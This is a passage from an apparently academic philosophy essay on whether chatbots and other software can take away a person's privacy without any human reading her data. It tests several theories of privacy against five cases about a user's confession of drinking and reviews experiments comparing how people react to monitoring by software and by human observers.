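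Some questions in *IP-Dialog* (2025), a test built from artificial dialogues, measure this second ability by asking for a prediction, ranking or decision that suits a particular user. On 50 such questions, human annotators working from a list of candidate attributes scored 68.8, while GPT-4o scored 81.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.4. The sample is small, and both models are well out of date. But even those models were at least as good as the annotators at working out what follows from a fact about someone, which is much closer to what Brandom asks for than anything Xavier did.

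### Two grounds for strong access

Register and colleagues frame the same question as whether an AI system could have strong access to information, rather than only the weak access of a security camera. They call strong access direct if the system itself perceives or understands the information, and indirect if the system enables a person to learn it, as the flagging software does in Case D. Machines can uncontroversially give people strong access, but whether they can have it themselves is controversial and depends on what strong access requires.

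They mention two candidates and think that at least one is probably enough. The first is semantic understanding, which means grasping what information means. In its favor, they argue that strong access matters largely because it lets others interpret us, and that interpreting someone is plausibly just understanding information about her. The second is phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. The idea is that an observer's knowing something about Ana could be good or bad in itself only if the observer were conscious.

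Register and colleagues expect AI agents to be capable of strong access "relatively soon", and before they are conscious, if understanding is enough for it. If strong access requires consciousness, they think AI agents are less likely to be capable of it soon, but that it is still possible.

People who disagree about whether machines understand often disagree about what understanding is. The best-known argument against machine understanding is John Searle's 1980 Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program, since it too only follows rules for handling symbols. A common reply is that the man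 is just one part of the system, and the system as a whole might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

If Searle is right, better performance, including the results on inference, will never settle whether a model understands. If understanding is instead an ability to draw the right conclusions, revise them and use them, then the best current models have a good deal of it, with some odd gaps. The second sense seems more relevant to privacy, because Ana worries about the conclusions a reader will draw from her message. Few people in her position would be reassured to hear that the reader had drawn them all correctly but, on Searle's view, had not really understood her.

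Whether an AI system could be conscious is harder to settle. Some hold that the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness, and others that it may need a living body or something else that computers lack. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness: A Skeptical Overview* (2026) devotes a chapter to ten features that might be essential to consciousness. Christopher Register, who led the work on strong access, suspected that language models are not conscious and cannot think, but did not find this obvious, as he wrote in the comments under a blog post about a wearable chatbot called Friend (Register, 2024).

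### Trying both grounds on Case B

Suppose first that understanding is enough. Whether Ana loses any privacy in Case B then depends on which program processed her message. A traditional spell-checker compares each word with a dictionary. It can mark "drnik" as a mistake, but it draws no conclusion about Ana, so she loses no privacy. A chatbot that replies with advice about drinking has drawn a conclusion about her, so she loses some privacy.

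That seems a sensible place for the line, though it has some surprising results. A human proofreader who corrects the spelling in Ana's confession has still read it, even if he was only asked to look for typing errors. Register and colleagues define strong access by what the observer is capable of understanding, so a spell-checker that uses a language model, as many now do, may be in the same position as the proofreader. It could then take away some of Ana's privacy, even though a spell-checker without a language model could underline the same word and take away none.

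A simple classifier that labels the message "problem drinker, 93 per cent" falls between the spell-checker and the chatbot. It has formed a belief about Ana if reliability is the only test, but not by Brandom's test, because it has no grasp of what drinking is or what follows from it. I do not see how someone who prefers one test could be persuaded to accept the other. This is awkward because software that sorts people into risk groups or advertising categories often works much like this classifier.

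Deletion also matters. If privacy depends on what the other party knows, as Kerr says, then Ana loses some while the chatbot processes her message and gets it back when the program deletes everything. A human reader forgets slowly and unreliably. So even someone who thinks the chatbot is an observer can say that Case B involves a much smaller loss than Case A.

Understanding also poses a problem for a possible benefit of AI that Register and colleagues raise, "accessless" therapy, in which a patient confides in a chatbot but nobody learns anything. This would be possible if the chatbot is not capable of strong access and the company keeps people away from the data. But a program that helps Ana with her drinking has to follow what she tells it, notice what she avoids, and remember on Thursday what she said on Monday. The better it does this, the harder it is to deny that it understands her.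 If understanding is enough for strong access, good therapy cannot be accessless. Good therapy could be accessless only if strong access requires consciousness.

If only a conscious system can count as an observer, Ana would lose privacy to a conscious chatbot but none to an unconscious one that gave her exactly the same replies and deleted her message at the same moment. She could never tell which was which, and her life would go the same way with either.

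That does not refute the view. The victim of Doyle's perfect voyeur cannot detect any difference either, yet many people think the voyeur wrongs her. Someone who thinks a hidden human watcher matters even when the watching has no consequences cannot dismiss a machine's consciousness just because it has no consequences.

The voyeur is conscious and also understands what he sees, so his case does not show which of these features matters. The cat in Elliott and Soifer's example suggests that consciousness alone is not enough. To see whether it is necessary, imagine a colleague who half-hears some gossip about Ana while thinking about something else. He never consciously takes it in, but from then on he trusts her a little less and stops giving her important work. Ana would surely mind the opinion he has formed of her, even though he has never had a conscious thought about it. Someone who thinks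 consciousness is necessary can answer that the colleague is at least a conscious being, which a chatbot may not be. But it is then unclear what his consciousness contributes to her loss.

Perhaps consciousness matters because it lets an observer have feelings about the person observed. A person who learns that Ana drinks may feel pity or contempt for her, while an unconscious machine can feel neither. For anyone who cares how others see her, being despised is arguably worse than having a program correctly categorize her. This is a good reason to think that Ana loses more to a conscious reader, but a weaker reason to think that she loses nothing to a reader that understands her, remembers what she said and treats her accordingly, but feels nothing about it.

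## Accounts on which the kind of observer matters less

It is hard to say whether Ana's chatbot understands her, and harder to say whether it is conscious, so it would be useful to have an account of privacy that could judge her five cases without answering either question. Control theorists ask whether Ana decided where her message went. Nissenbaum asks whether it went where messages of that kind should go, and philosophers in the republican tradition ask who could now use it against her. The nature of the observer matters less to all of them than to Posner or Macnish, though it is hard to ignore completely.

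### Tapping a silent telephone

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, argue for a control account of the right to privacy with a story about two neighbours. Smith secretly taps Jones's phone, but Jones is away for months and nobody uses it. Smith hears nothing, yet Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think he has clearly violated Jones's right to privacy. This is hard to explain if a violation requires actual access. Defenders of that view could reply that Smith does learn that nobody used the phone. But Mainz and Uhrenfeldt find the violation just as clear if the tap also breaks without Smith noticing, so that he doesn't learn even that.

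Macnish could reply that someone can do wrong by trying to take something even if they never get it, as he says about the foiled spy with the laser microphone. But it is less obvious that Jones, who is away on holiday, has lost any privacy.

By control, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt mean "negative control", the ability to stop someone who is actually trying to get at the information. Someone violates Ana's right to privacy when she loses this ability against her will, through actions for which they are responsible. Negative control does not include the ability to get information across to people. If Smith wants to tell a colleague about his sex life and the colleague puts his fingers in his ears, nobody has violated Smith's privacy. Nor does negative control require that nobody else is able to look. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that sees through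 walls, and Mainz and Uhrenfeldt agree with her that he violates nobody's right to privacy until he points it at a house.

The account mentions responsibility because people can also lose control by accident. If the wind blows a diary out of your bag and a passer-by cannot help reading some of it as he picks it up, he has had access to it but has not violated your right. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt also apply this to Macnish's diary in the café. They agree that nobody violated the owner's right, but they think this is because he left the diary there himself. On their view, this would be true whether the stranger kept it shut or saw a page by accident.

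On this account, the kind of observer matters less because the violator is whoever took away the victim's control. A phone tap can't understand a conversation, but Smith is responsible for the tap whether or not he ever listens. It also doesn't matter whether the victim is pleased with the result. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt describe someone who nervously rehearses an apology with a friend while the person she has hurt spitefully listens in. She is relieved to learn that she no longer has to apologise face to face, but the eavesdropper has still violated her right. So the company in Case D, where a reviewer reads Ana's message after software flags it, could not defend itself by showing that Ana was glad of the help that followed.

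Case C, in which the company keeps the message but nobody has opened it, is harder. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt conclude that the NSA violates people's right to privacy by storing their data, even if no employee ever looks. This does not fit their definition very well, because an agency that could read the stored emails but has not tried to is more like Thomson's neighbour, who has built his device but not used it, than like Smith. They could answer that collecting the emails was already an attempt to access them, as installing the tap was. That is a fair answer for an agency that copies emails in secret, but Ana sent her message to the company. She has not lost control against her will if she knew the company would keep it, though she probably has if she thought it would disappear.

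Being able to choose between companies would not make the loss voluntary. In Futuria, an imaginary country, the law forces every twenty-year-old to give very personal information to one of fifty private companies. A woman called Sarah can keep hers from any company she dislikes, but Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think the law still violates her right, because she cannot keep it from all of them. Ana would be in a similar position if she could choose which chatbot to use but could get help with her drinking only through a chatbot.

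Control theorists also disagree about Case B, in which a program processes the message and deletes it. Beate Rössler, a control theorist quoted by Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, describes privacy as protection against unwanted access "by other people", and a program is not a person. Register and colleagues describe control over access "in any form", and add that people lack control over whatever an AI agent can infer about them without their say. Adam Moore, also a control theorist, imagines a snoop who X-rays someone's safe but has no short-term memory, so he immediately forgets what he saw. Moore thinks the snoop still violates the owner's right. A program that scanned Ana's unsent draft without permission and deleted it would closely resemble the snoop, except that the snoop is a person. Even if control theorists don't need to know whether anyone has looked, they still need to know who or what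 could count as looking.

### Being the source of what others learn

The philosopher Leonhard Menges is also a control theorist, but he thinks people lose no privacy while their information remains unread. In *Convergence of the source control and actual access accounts of privacy*, Asgarinia (2023) traces his view to a debate about moral responsibility. Suppose a man shoots someone for reasons of his own, unaware that a third person would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. He could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible because the shooting came from his own wishes. Menges calls this kind of control "source control".

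Menges applies the idea to a new version of the café. The stranger has decided to read the diary's last entry before three o'clock, and nobody is strong enough to stop her. At five to three the owner comes back and happens to ask her to read it. She reads it because he wanted her to, so Menges thinks he has kept his privacy. On this view, people have privacy as long as any information about them that reaches others does so because they wanted it to. In Case C Ana's message has not reached anyone, so she has lost no privacy. Macnish would agree, although he rejects control accounts.

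In *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) argues that the usual control accounts of the right to privacy count too many things as violations. Suppose you email friends abroad to say you have fallen in love, and your housemate hacks the mail provider so that the message arrives as gibberish. Your housemate has taken away your choice about what your friends know, but it would be odd to call this an invasion of privacy when nobody has learned anything. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt can probably avoid this objection, because their negative control is only the ability to keep people out, which the housemate has not affected.

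Menges himself proposes that others have a duty not to make personal information about someone flow unless the flow expresses her "deep self" and does not conflict with it. Weightier reasons can override the duty. He defines a person's deep self as the things she stably wants for their own sake. He doesn't require her to have reflected on these wants, because small children have privacy rights too. For example, a three-year-old with chickenpox loves it when her grandfather nurses her, but has never thought about whether she should. Her father obviously does her no wrong by telling the grandfather that she is ill.

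Ana's desires probably conflict. She may deeply want to stop drinking and also deeply want nobody at work to find out. Menges discusses a woman, Yella, who wants to fight discrimination against homosexuals but also wants not to suffer it herself. If a friend outs Yella to help the cause, the friend serves one desire but frustrates the other, and infringes her right. Someone who passed Ana's message to her employer's counselling service might wrong her in the same way, even if they meant well.

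Ana could permit this. Menges thinks people can waive a right on a passing impulse, so she may have waived hers for the chatbot by typing her message late at night, even if she regrets it by morning. She has not waived it for her insurer, but in Case E only the insurer's software has her message. Menges describes a flow as information passing from one party to another, or from not being known to being known, so he needs to decide whether software can be a party or know anything. If it can do neither, the insurer has used the information without making it flow, and Ana has no privacy complaint on his account.

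### Counting risk as an infringement

Many people feel that something is already wrong in Case C, and this is one of the main attractions of a control account. Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, shows that an access theorist can agree with them. He imagines a prisoner whose cell has a hatch that somebody else controls but never opens, and a hacker who removes the protection from someone's private cloud files, which nobody then reads. An access theorist could say that people infringe the right to privacy either by accessing private matters or by putting them at risk of being accessed by someone else. This would make both the hatch and the hacking infringements without appealing to control.

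Private matters are always at some risk, so Lundgren suggests counting only substantial increases in that risk. Another option, which he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is that the right gives way when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed to it. He argues only that access theorists could adopt these ideas, not that they should.

It would suit Case C rather well. Whether Ana could stop the company's staff from reading her message is close to a yes-or-no question, and the answer is no. But it surely matters to her whether two engineers or two thousand contractors can open the file, and risk captures that difference. In Case B there is no risk, because nobody could ever have read the message.

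Lundgren also considers a dummy camera, which can't record anything but makes people behave as if it could. To count this as an infringement, an access theorist would have to say that you infringe someone's right to privacy just by making her believe that her private matters are at risk, or even wonder whether they are. Lundgren thinks this confuses the right to privacy with a right to know that one's privacy is safe. He seems to be right, because otherwise the company in Case B would infringe Ana's right whenever she wasn't sure that it deleted her messages.

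Asgarinia goes further and claims that the access and source control accounts always agree once both are corrected. Her main example is Annabel, who has a rare genetic disorder that she wants to keep private. Annabel gives her DNA to a study of a more common disease, and a researcher works out from it that she has the disorder. Asgarinia reads Menges as saying that Annabel loses no privacy, because she chose to share the DNA. She thinks this is a mistake, so she revises the source control account to say that people also lose privacy when someone infers things from their information against their wishes. She also thinks Macnish is wrong that people lose privacy even when they tell a friend something on purpose. She therefore revises the access account to count only access to what people want to keep private, or what others have reason to think they want to keep private.

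She then applies the accounts to six cases. Before the repairs, the source control account implies a loss of privacy in two of them and the access account in five. After the repairs, both imply a loss in the same three.

Source control already requires that information reach somebody, which helps explain the agreement. Asgarinia's six cases don't include a tap on a silent phone, a case on which Mainz and Uhrenfeldt would still disagree with Macnish. But the example of Annabel matters for chatbots, since language models can infer a good deal that people never told them. Ana chose to say that she drinks, but she did not choose to share that she is drunk as she types, which the program could infer from her spelling and the time.

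### Tool, channel or recipient

According to Menges, whether the right to privacy protects a fact depends on the setting. People don't normally mind others knowing that they have two hands, but they would in a country that forced two-handed people to fight in an unjust war. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity centers on such settings. Most of its five parameters are easy to fill in for Ana. She is the subject and, at least at first, the sender. The type of information is a drinking problem and a fear of losing her job. The transmission rule, or the terms on which she shares it, might resemble a doctor's duty of confidentiality. The parameters are concrete enough that researchers have used them to build tests of AI assistants.

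The difficult parameter for Ana is the recipient. Register and colleagues define it as a "person or system" in a position to receive the information, so a chatbot can be one without understanding the information. They think AI agents will often be a new kind of recipient, because these agents have different abilities from the people whose roles they take over. For example, patients may confide in a therapist partly because the therapist can empathise with them, so confiding in a program that can't is not quite the same thing.

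But one could also describe the chatbot as a tool, like a notebook. Ana would then be writing to herself, with no recipient, and a company that kept a copy would be like a stationer who secretly photocopies customers' diaries. Or one could describe it as a channel, like the post. The company could then carry the message to whoever is at the other end, but not open it or keep it after delivery. If the chatbot is itself a recipient, like a counsellor, keeping notes might be normal, because a counsellor needs to remember earlier sessions.

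Case C therefore depends on which description fits, and that may change from one minute to the next. Ana can use the same program as a tool when she asks it to correct her spelling, then as a channel when she asks it to translate a letter to her doctor, and then as something like a counsellor when she asks what she should do about her drinking. But Case E doesn't depend on the description. Nobody thinks it acceptable to pass someone's confession to an insurance company, whether it was written in a notebook, sent by post or made to a counsellor.

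Nissenbaum also asks whether a new practice serves the purposes of its setting. Register and colleagues apply this test to the rule that therapists keep confidences unless a client seems likely to hurt herself or someone else. An AI therapist that raised the alarm too easily would break confidences needlessly, and one that raised it too rarely would leave people in danger. Clients who could not tell which kind they had might say less, which is bad for therapy. On this reasoning, a reviewer might properly read a message about suicide, but the reviewer in Case D lacks that justification because Ana wrote only that she drinks too much and might lose her job.

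A chatbot can also change the type of information the recipient receives. Register and colleagues compare it to a doctor who can read minds. The recipient is the same, but the doctor now learns things that patients never chose to tell. So even Case B can involve a breach if the chatbot infers much more than Ana told it.

The theory's main weakness here is that it can't settle Case C until someone has said what kind of thing the chatbot is, and the company that sells it has an interest in the answer. The company could advertise the chatbot as a friend who remembers everything, but treat it as a tool in the terms of service. Nissenbaum's question about purposes helps a little, because one can ask whether keeping the message helps Ana. But people who agree with Nissenbaum about everything else could still disagree about whether it does.

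### Power that nobody uses

Neo-republicans think Ana is worse off before anyone opens her file. They call her position domination, because someone is able to interfere arbitrarily with her choices. Stahl (2016), in *Indiscriminate mass surveillance and the public sphere*, attributes the general idea to Philip Pettit and others, and its application to surveillance to Quentin Skinner. Skinner thinks it makes no difference that a government has not abused the information it gathered.

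Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applies the idea to three groups of people who lose privacy: those who then suffer interference, those who know about the loss but suffer no interference, and those who neither know about it nor suffer anything. The last group includes the victim of Doyle's perfect voyeur. A republican can say that the voyeur has power over her as long as he could use what he saw, whether or not he does.

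Suppose again that the company in Case C is Ana's employer. Her manager has never opened the file and may be a kind person. Ana still has a reason to hesitate before complaining about unpaid overtime. If she doesn't know about the file, she may complain freely, but the manager could look her up and use what she wrote. It makes no difference whether the software that stores the file understands it.

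A republican, who objects to domination, should worry more about Case C than Case A. In Case C, Ana's employer could ruin her, even though nobody has read anything. The stranger in Case A reads every word, but he can do almost nothing to her if he has no idea who she is. Macnish, by contrast, finds a loss of privacy only in Case A. Many people would mind the stranger's reading even if he could do almost nothing to them, so domination can't be all that is bad about losing privacy. It explains why people fear what others might do to them, but it explains embarrassment less well.

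The argument can also apply before anyone has collected any data. *how to be free when the state is watching* (2025) treats a state's likely capacity for mass surveillance as domination, whether or not the state ever carries it out. If that is right, Ana may be dominated even in Case B. The company deletes her messages today, but if nothing prevents it from starting to keep them tomorrow, she depends on its goodwill.

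Stahl objects that surveillance alone never puts anyone in a position to interfere. However much a government knows about its citizens, strong constitutional rights could still stop it from using the information against them. If it has no such restraints, he thinks the domination comes from the lack of restraints rather than from the surveillance. So the republican argument can't explain why many people think there is something wrong with mass surveillance in itself.

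Republicans could accept much of this. Ana does seem freer if the company records every time an employee opens a file and she can take the company to court, even though the file is the same. But such rules only help if somebody notices when people break them, and it is easy to read a file secretly. *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* goes further and argues that surveillance has outgrown the institutions republicans traditionally rely on to check power. It proposes either a dedicated power to counter surveillance or stronger privacy. If the paper is right, deleting the message protects Ana better than a rule about who may read it.

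Stahl thinks surveillance is a kind of political power over groups. Feminist consciousness-raising groups, for instance, needed women to talk without men present. The women had no particular secrets, but having men there would have changed how they dealt with each other. Stahl thinks a government that listens to everyone changes people's relationships in a similar way, even if it only stores what they say. This is plausible if people imagine the government listening. It is less clear that a program that transcribed the discussion and then deleted the transcript would have the same effect, so here too it may matter who people think is listening.

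### The five cases compared

In the table, Ana meant her message for a chatbot built on a current language model and did not agree to anyone else reading or using it. "Human-only access" is the view that only a person's reading counts, and "semantic understanding" is the view that reading by anything that understands counts. "Yes" means Ana loses privacy or someone infringes her right to it, except in the last row, where it means someone gains unchecked power over her. A dagger (†) marks verdicts that people who hold the same view disagree about.

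| Account | A: a stranger reads it | B: a program processes and deletes it | C: the company stores it unread | D: software flags it and a reviewer reads it | E: software acts on it and nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only access | Yes. A person reads it. | No. No person could read it. | No, unless a serious risk of reading is enough.† | Yes. The reviewer is a person. | No. The harm is real but is not a loss of privacy. |
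| Semantic understanding | Yes. The stranger understands it. | Only if the chatbot understands it.† | Not through storage, but perhaps through the chatbot, as in B.† | Yes. The reviewer understands it. | Only if the software understands it.† |
| Kerr's account | Yes. The stranger now has a well-founded belief about her. | Yes, until the program deletes what it knows. | Yes, if the chatbot can still use what it learned. A file alone believes nothing. | Yes. The reviewer forms a belief too. | Yes. Software forms a belief and acts on it. |
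| Control | Yes. She did not let him read it. | No, since she chose to send it, unless the chatbot infers more than she told it.† | Yes if she can no longer keep staff out against her will, no if information has to reach someone.† | Yes. She did not choose this reader. | Yes if control covers use by machines, no if it covers only what people learn.† |
| Contextual integrity | Yes. He has no place in the conversation. | No, if the chatbot keeps to what she told it. | Yes for a tool or a channel, perhaps not for something like a counsellor.† | Yes. Nobody was in danger, so confidentiality should hold. | Yes. Insurers should not get confessions. |
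| Non-domination | Hardly, if he does not know who she is. | No, unless the company's ability to start keeping messages is enough.† | Yes, unless rules really restrain the staff. Republicans differ on whether ordinary rules can.† | Yes, with the same exception as in C.† | Yes. The insurer uses its power and she cannot contest it. |

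## Harm and changed behaviour when no person looks

In Case E, nobody reads Ana's message, but software uses it to raise the price of her insurance. The accounts of privacy disagree about whether she has lost privacy, but she pays more either way. An observer can harm someone or change how she behaves whether or not it reduces her privacy, and people and machines do this in different ways.

A person who reads Ana's message can look down on her, pity her or tell the story at dinner. If he knows who she is, he can threaten to tell her employer, and if he had found photographs instead, he might desire her. Ordinary software does none of this. But people get tired, lose interest and forget, and they can follow only one conversation at a time, and these limits protect most of us from most observers.

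Calo (2010), in *Peeping HALs*, explains how artificial intelligence removes the limits on surveillance that come from needing people to do it. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, suggested that many governments did little wiretapping perhaps only because an agent had to listen to every call. Speech recognition software could discard the dull conversations and pass on the rest. Calo thinks Weizenbaum was right about this, but wrong to think that speech recognition would have few other uses.

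Machines can ask questions as well as listen. The US Army's website had a virtual recruiter, SGT Star, which could talk to thousands of people at once, and the Army kept a record of everything they typed. At that time, gay people could serve only if they did not disclose their sexuality. A man might ask SGT Star about this policy when he would never ask a human sergeant, and Calo found it unclear whether the Army could use the transcript to reject him.

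Software can also combine Ana's message with others she wrote years ago, and language models can infer things she never mentioned. So a human reader can hurt her in more ways than a machine can, but a machine can hurt everybody at once.

### Consequences and intelligence

In *Privacy, Computers, and Consequences*, Jay Stanley (2012), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argued that an observer's intelligence does not determine whether its attention is harmful. Many people find a computer's attention harmless because computers are less intelligent than people, or were until recently. Stanley agrees that intelligence affects how well an eavesdropper understands us. In a post the day before, he had imagined a subtle listener who hears someone rage against globalisation and realises that the speaker is only amusing his friends. A crude filter might catch the words "globalization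 really sucks" and label the speaker an activist, even if he was being sarcastic and sat on the board of an international bank.

Stanley thinks people fear that their words will "reverberate", meaning spread and come back to hurt them. He retells a story from the novelist Milan Kundera about a leader of the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak reform movement of 1968. The police recorded him saying the sort of thing that everyone says in private to a friend, and ruined him by broadcasting the conversations on the radio.

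Stanley points out that people relax in front of others when being observed can have no consequences. They talk freely near someone who doesn't speak their language and tell secrets to a stranger in a stuck lift. Observation by a computer can have many consequences if the computer is on a network. A program that monitors email can alert an analyst or other computers, which can then treat the writer differently without any person taking part. Stanley thinks the best confidants are intelligent but cut off from the rest of one's life, like a priest or a doctor, and that the worst observers are stupid but well connected. By that standard, a crude program at Ana's insurer would be among the worst.

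Stanley goes further and says that embarrassment is only a form of fear, which is harder to believe. A hotel guest abroad will blush if a stranger walks in while she is undressing, even though she will never see him again. Stanley would reply that some small chance of consequences always remains, but people blush too quickly and too reliably for that to be the whole explanation. The stranger in the lift hears only what the speaker chose to say. If he had read the same secret on her phone, she would probably mind, although he would be no more able to hurt her. So Stanley gives a good reason to worry about machines that can affect our lives, but he does not show that consequences are all we care about.

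When Google introduced Gmail, one of its executives compared worrying about the scanning of emails to worrying about your dog seeing you naked. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) agrees that nobody minds the dog. Elliott and Soifer would explain this by how the animal perceives us, as they do for the neighbour's cat. Schneier thinks the dog is harmless because it can't remember the details or tell anyone, and because no court order could get the information out of it.

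Google may promise that it keeps no copy and that its software alerts nobody, but Gmail's users have no way to check. If Google does keep a copy, a hacker may steal it, the company may find a new use for it, or the FBI may demand it.

Schneier accepts that we would have no reason to worry about a computer as isolated as a dog, like the one in Case B. So he and Posner agree about that case for different reasons, but Schneier doubts that Ana could ever know she was in it.

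He also considers what happens when an algorithm is wrong about someone. If it shows her an advertisement for something she doesn't want, she loses almost nothing. But algorithms also affect credit ratings, airport searches and the choice of drone targets, where a mistake can do great damage.

Case E is an objective privacy harm in Calo's sense, because the insurer uses Ana's message against her in a way she did not expect. His definition doesn't require anyone to read the message. It also distinguishes between two ways an insurer might learn that Ana drinks, which Elliott and Soifer struggled to do. If she states it on the application form, she expects the insurer to use it, so the higher price is not a privacy harm unless she had no real choice about answering. The higher price is a privacy harm if software finds it in her message.

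Calo also wants his categories to show when a complaint is really about another value, such as equality. For example, if the software charged Ana more because she is a woman, which she has never hidden, her complaint would be more about discrimination than privacy.

### Machines that seem like somebody

Calo's other category, subjective harm, is the unwelcome feeling that someone is watching. In *Peeping HALs* he argues that machines can cause this feeling by themselves if they have faces or voices or can hold a conversation, because people react to such machines as though a person were there. The social scientist Sherry Turkle, for example, found herself competing with another visitor for the attention of Cog, a robot she met at MIT in the 1990s.

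Even a picture of eyes may change how people behave. Researchers at Harvard had 96 volunteers play a game in which they could give money away anonymously. Those who saw a photograph of Kismet, a robot with large eyes, gave about 30 per cent more. British psychologists found that people paid for their coffee far more often when the picture above the honesty box showed eyes rather than flowers. Later attempts to reproduce such effects have had mixed results, so these experiments are weak evidence on their own. Better evidence supports the broader claim that people treat computers socially, for instance by responding to flattery from them.

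If Calo is right, a talking mirror or car could take away someone's sense of being alone without collecting any information about her. He thinks this matters because people need what the privacy scholar Alan Westin called time "off stage", when they can be angry or silly without an audience. *People Can Be So Fake*, another of Calo's articles, makes the same argument about any technology that imitates human voices, faces or language. American privacy law offers little protection against this, because it mainly regulates what happens to information. Calo looks for legal support in a New York case in which the court let the buyer of a reputedly haunted house out of the purchase, even though ghosts do not exist.

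Ana's chatbot seems much more like a person than a picture of eyes does, because it replies to her confession with sympathy. In Case B, she might therefore feel that somebody has heard her when no person has. If she welcomes that feeling, Calo would not count it as a harm.

Roadside signs that show drivers their speed have no face. In a post on the ACLU of Texas website, Stanley notes that these signs identify nobody and report nothing, yet they reliably get drivers to slow down. He expected the effect to fade as drivers learned that speeding past the signs had no consequences. Calo thinks such reactions are hard-wired and cites two studies in which they did not fade, but Stanley calls this evidence thin. Stanley also suggests that the signs may work by reminding drivers that police officers and neighbours can see how fast they are going, in which case the drivers are reacting to people rather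 than to the signs.

### Two sets of experiments with opposite results

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people would rather have software or a person monitor them. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found that people preferred software in all five of its experiments, which had a total of 3,499 participants. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found in four experiments that people mostly reacted worse to software.

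The table gives one main result from each experiment. Higher scores are more favourable in every row, and all scores except the number of ideas are on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

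| Experiment | Participants and task | Measure | Software | Person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raveendhran and Fast, 1 | 117 students choose a tracker for a test | Willingness to use it | 5.10 | 3.81 | 0.64 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, 2 | 215 MBA students compare two job offers | Likelihood of accepting | 3.54 | 2.66 | 0.54 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, 3 | 1,101 employed adults imagine wearing a badge | Acceptance | 3.10 | 2.70 | ≈0.22 |
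| Raveendhran and Fast, 4 | 1,063 adults imagine wearing a badge, or no monitoring | Motivation from enjoying the work | 4.91 | 4.64 (a coworker) | ≈0.18 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, 5 | 1,003 adults imagine an optional smartwatch at work | Acceptance | 3.81 | 3.30 | ≈0.27 |
| Schlund and Zitek, 1 | 107 adults recall being monitored | Felt autonomy | 2.81 | 3.32 | 0.32 |
| Schlund and Zitek, 2 | 157 students invent theme park attractions | Number of ideas | 6.07 | 8.37 | 0.52 |
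| Schlund and Zitek, 3 | 117 students do the same task | Felt autonomy | 3.91 | 4.61 | 0.70 |
| Schlund and Zitek, 4 | 814 adults imagine a call centre that evaluates them | Felt autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 | 0.30 |

(The 814 people in the last row include about half who imagined a call centre that monitored them only to help them improve.)

In Raveendhran and Fast's first experiment, students read about two versions of an app that would track them during a test and text them feedback, one run by an algorithm and the other by a company analyst. Made to choose, 79 per cent picked the algorithm. The second experiment used two job offers that differed only in whether software or an analyst handled the data from a badge that tracked social interactions at work. The MBA students expected to feel freer and worry less about other people's opinions if software handled the data. Raveendhran and Fast conclude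 that people accept tracking by software more readily because they don't expect software to judge them.

Most of the scores for the software are below 4, the middle of the scale, so these results do not show that people liked it. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated the job experiment with a third company that monitored nobody, people preferred that company to the other two.

Schlund and Zitek put students under surveillance instead of asking them to imagine it. In the second experiment, groups on a Zoom call suggested themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored them. The feed was a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes. Compared with those under the assistant, students under the supposed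 AI produced about a quarter fewer ideas, and more of them criticised the monitoring afterwards (31 per cent against 7 per cent).

The assistant had spoken to the students while the AI had only sent text, which could explain some of this. In their third experiment, Schlund and Zitek therefore gave both groups the same written message and kept a silent Zoom account in the room throughout. The gap shrank, but students monitored by the AI still produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7). Feeling less autonomy seemed to explain why they criticised the AI more, but not why they produced fewer ideas.

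In the same experiment, the students felt that the AI invaded their privacy more than a person did. Schlund and Zitek (2021) had already reported this pattern in *I'll be Watching You*, across four studies that compared AI with human managers. The result is surprising if Elliott and Soifer are right that people mind being observed because they care how others perceive them, since the AI was less of a perceiver than a person is. Elliott and Soifer could reply that the students were mistaken, or that the students were worried about control and called it "privacy".

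### Judges, critics and mistakes

Schlund and Zitek adapted their autonomy scale from Raveendhran and Fast's, so the two teams were not simply measuring different things. The purpose of the monitoring may explain why their results differ. In Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment, people who imagined that a call centre was evaluating them felt less autonomous under an algorithm than under a person. When the purpose was only to give them feedback to help them improve, that difference disappeared. They then felt slightly more autonomous under the algorithm (3.18 against 3.03), but this could easily be due to chance.

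But the purpose of the data does not fully explain why people preferred software to a person. In their third experiment, Raveendhran and Fast told half of the participants that the badge data would be used only for their own development, and the other half that the company would use it for business and personnel decisions. The second group liked the badge less, but preferred software to a person by a similar margin (2.91 to 2.59, compared with 3.28 to 2.81 in the first group).

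The two experiments may have given the software different jobs. Raveendhran and Fast's software analysed the data, and then "your company" made the decisions, which most people would take to mean managers. Schlund and Zitek's algorithm analysed the calls to evaluate the worker. This difference may matter because, as Raveendhran and Fast suggest, employees could accept tracking by software but object to software that makes personnel decisions alone.

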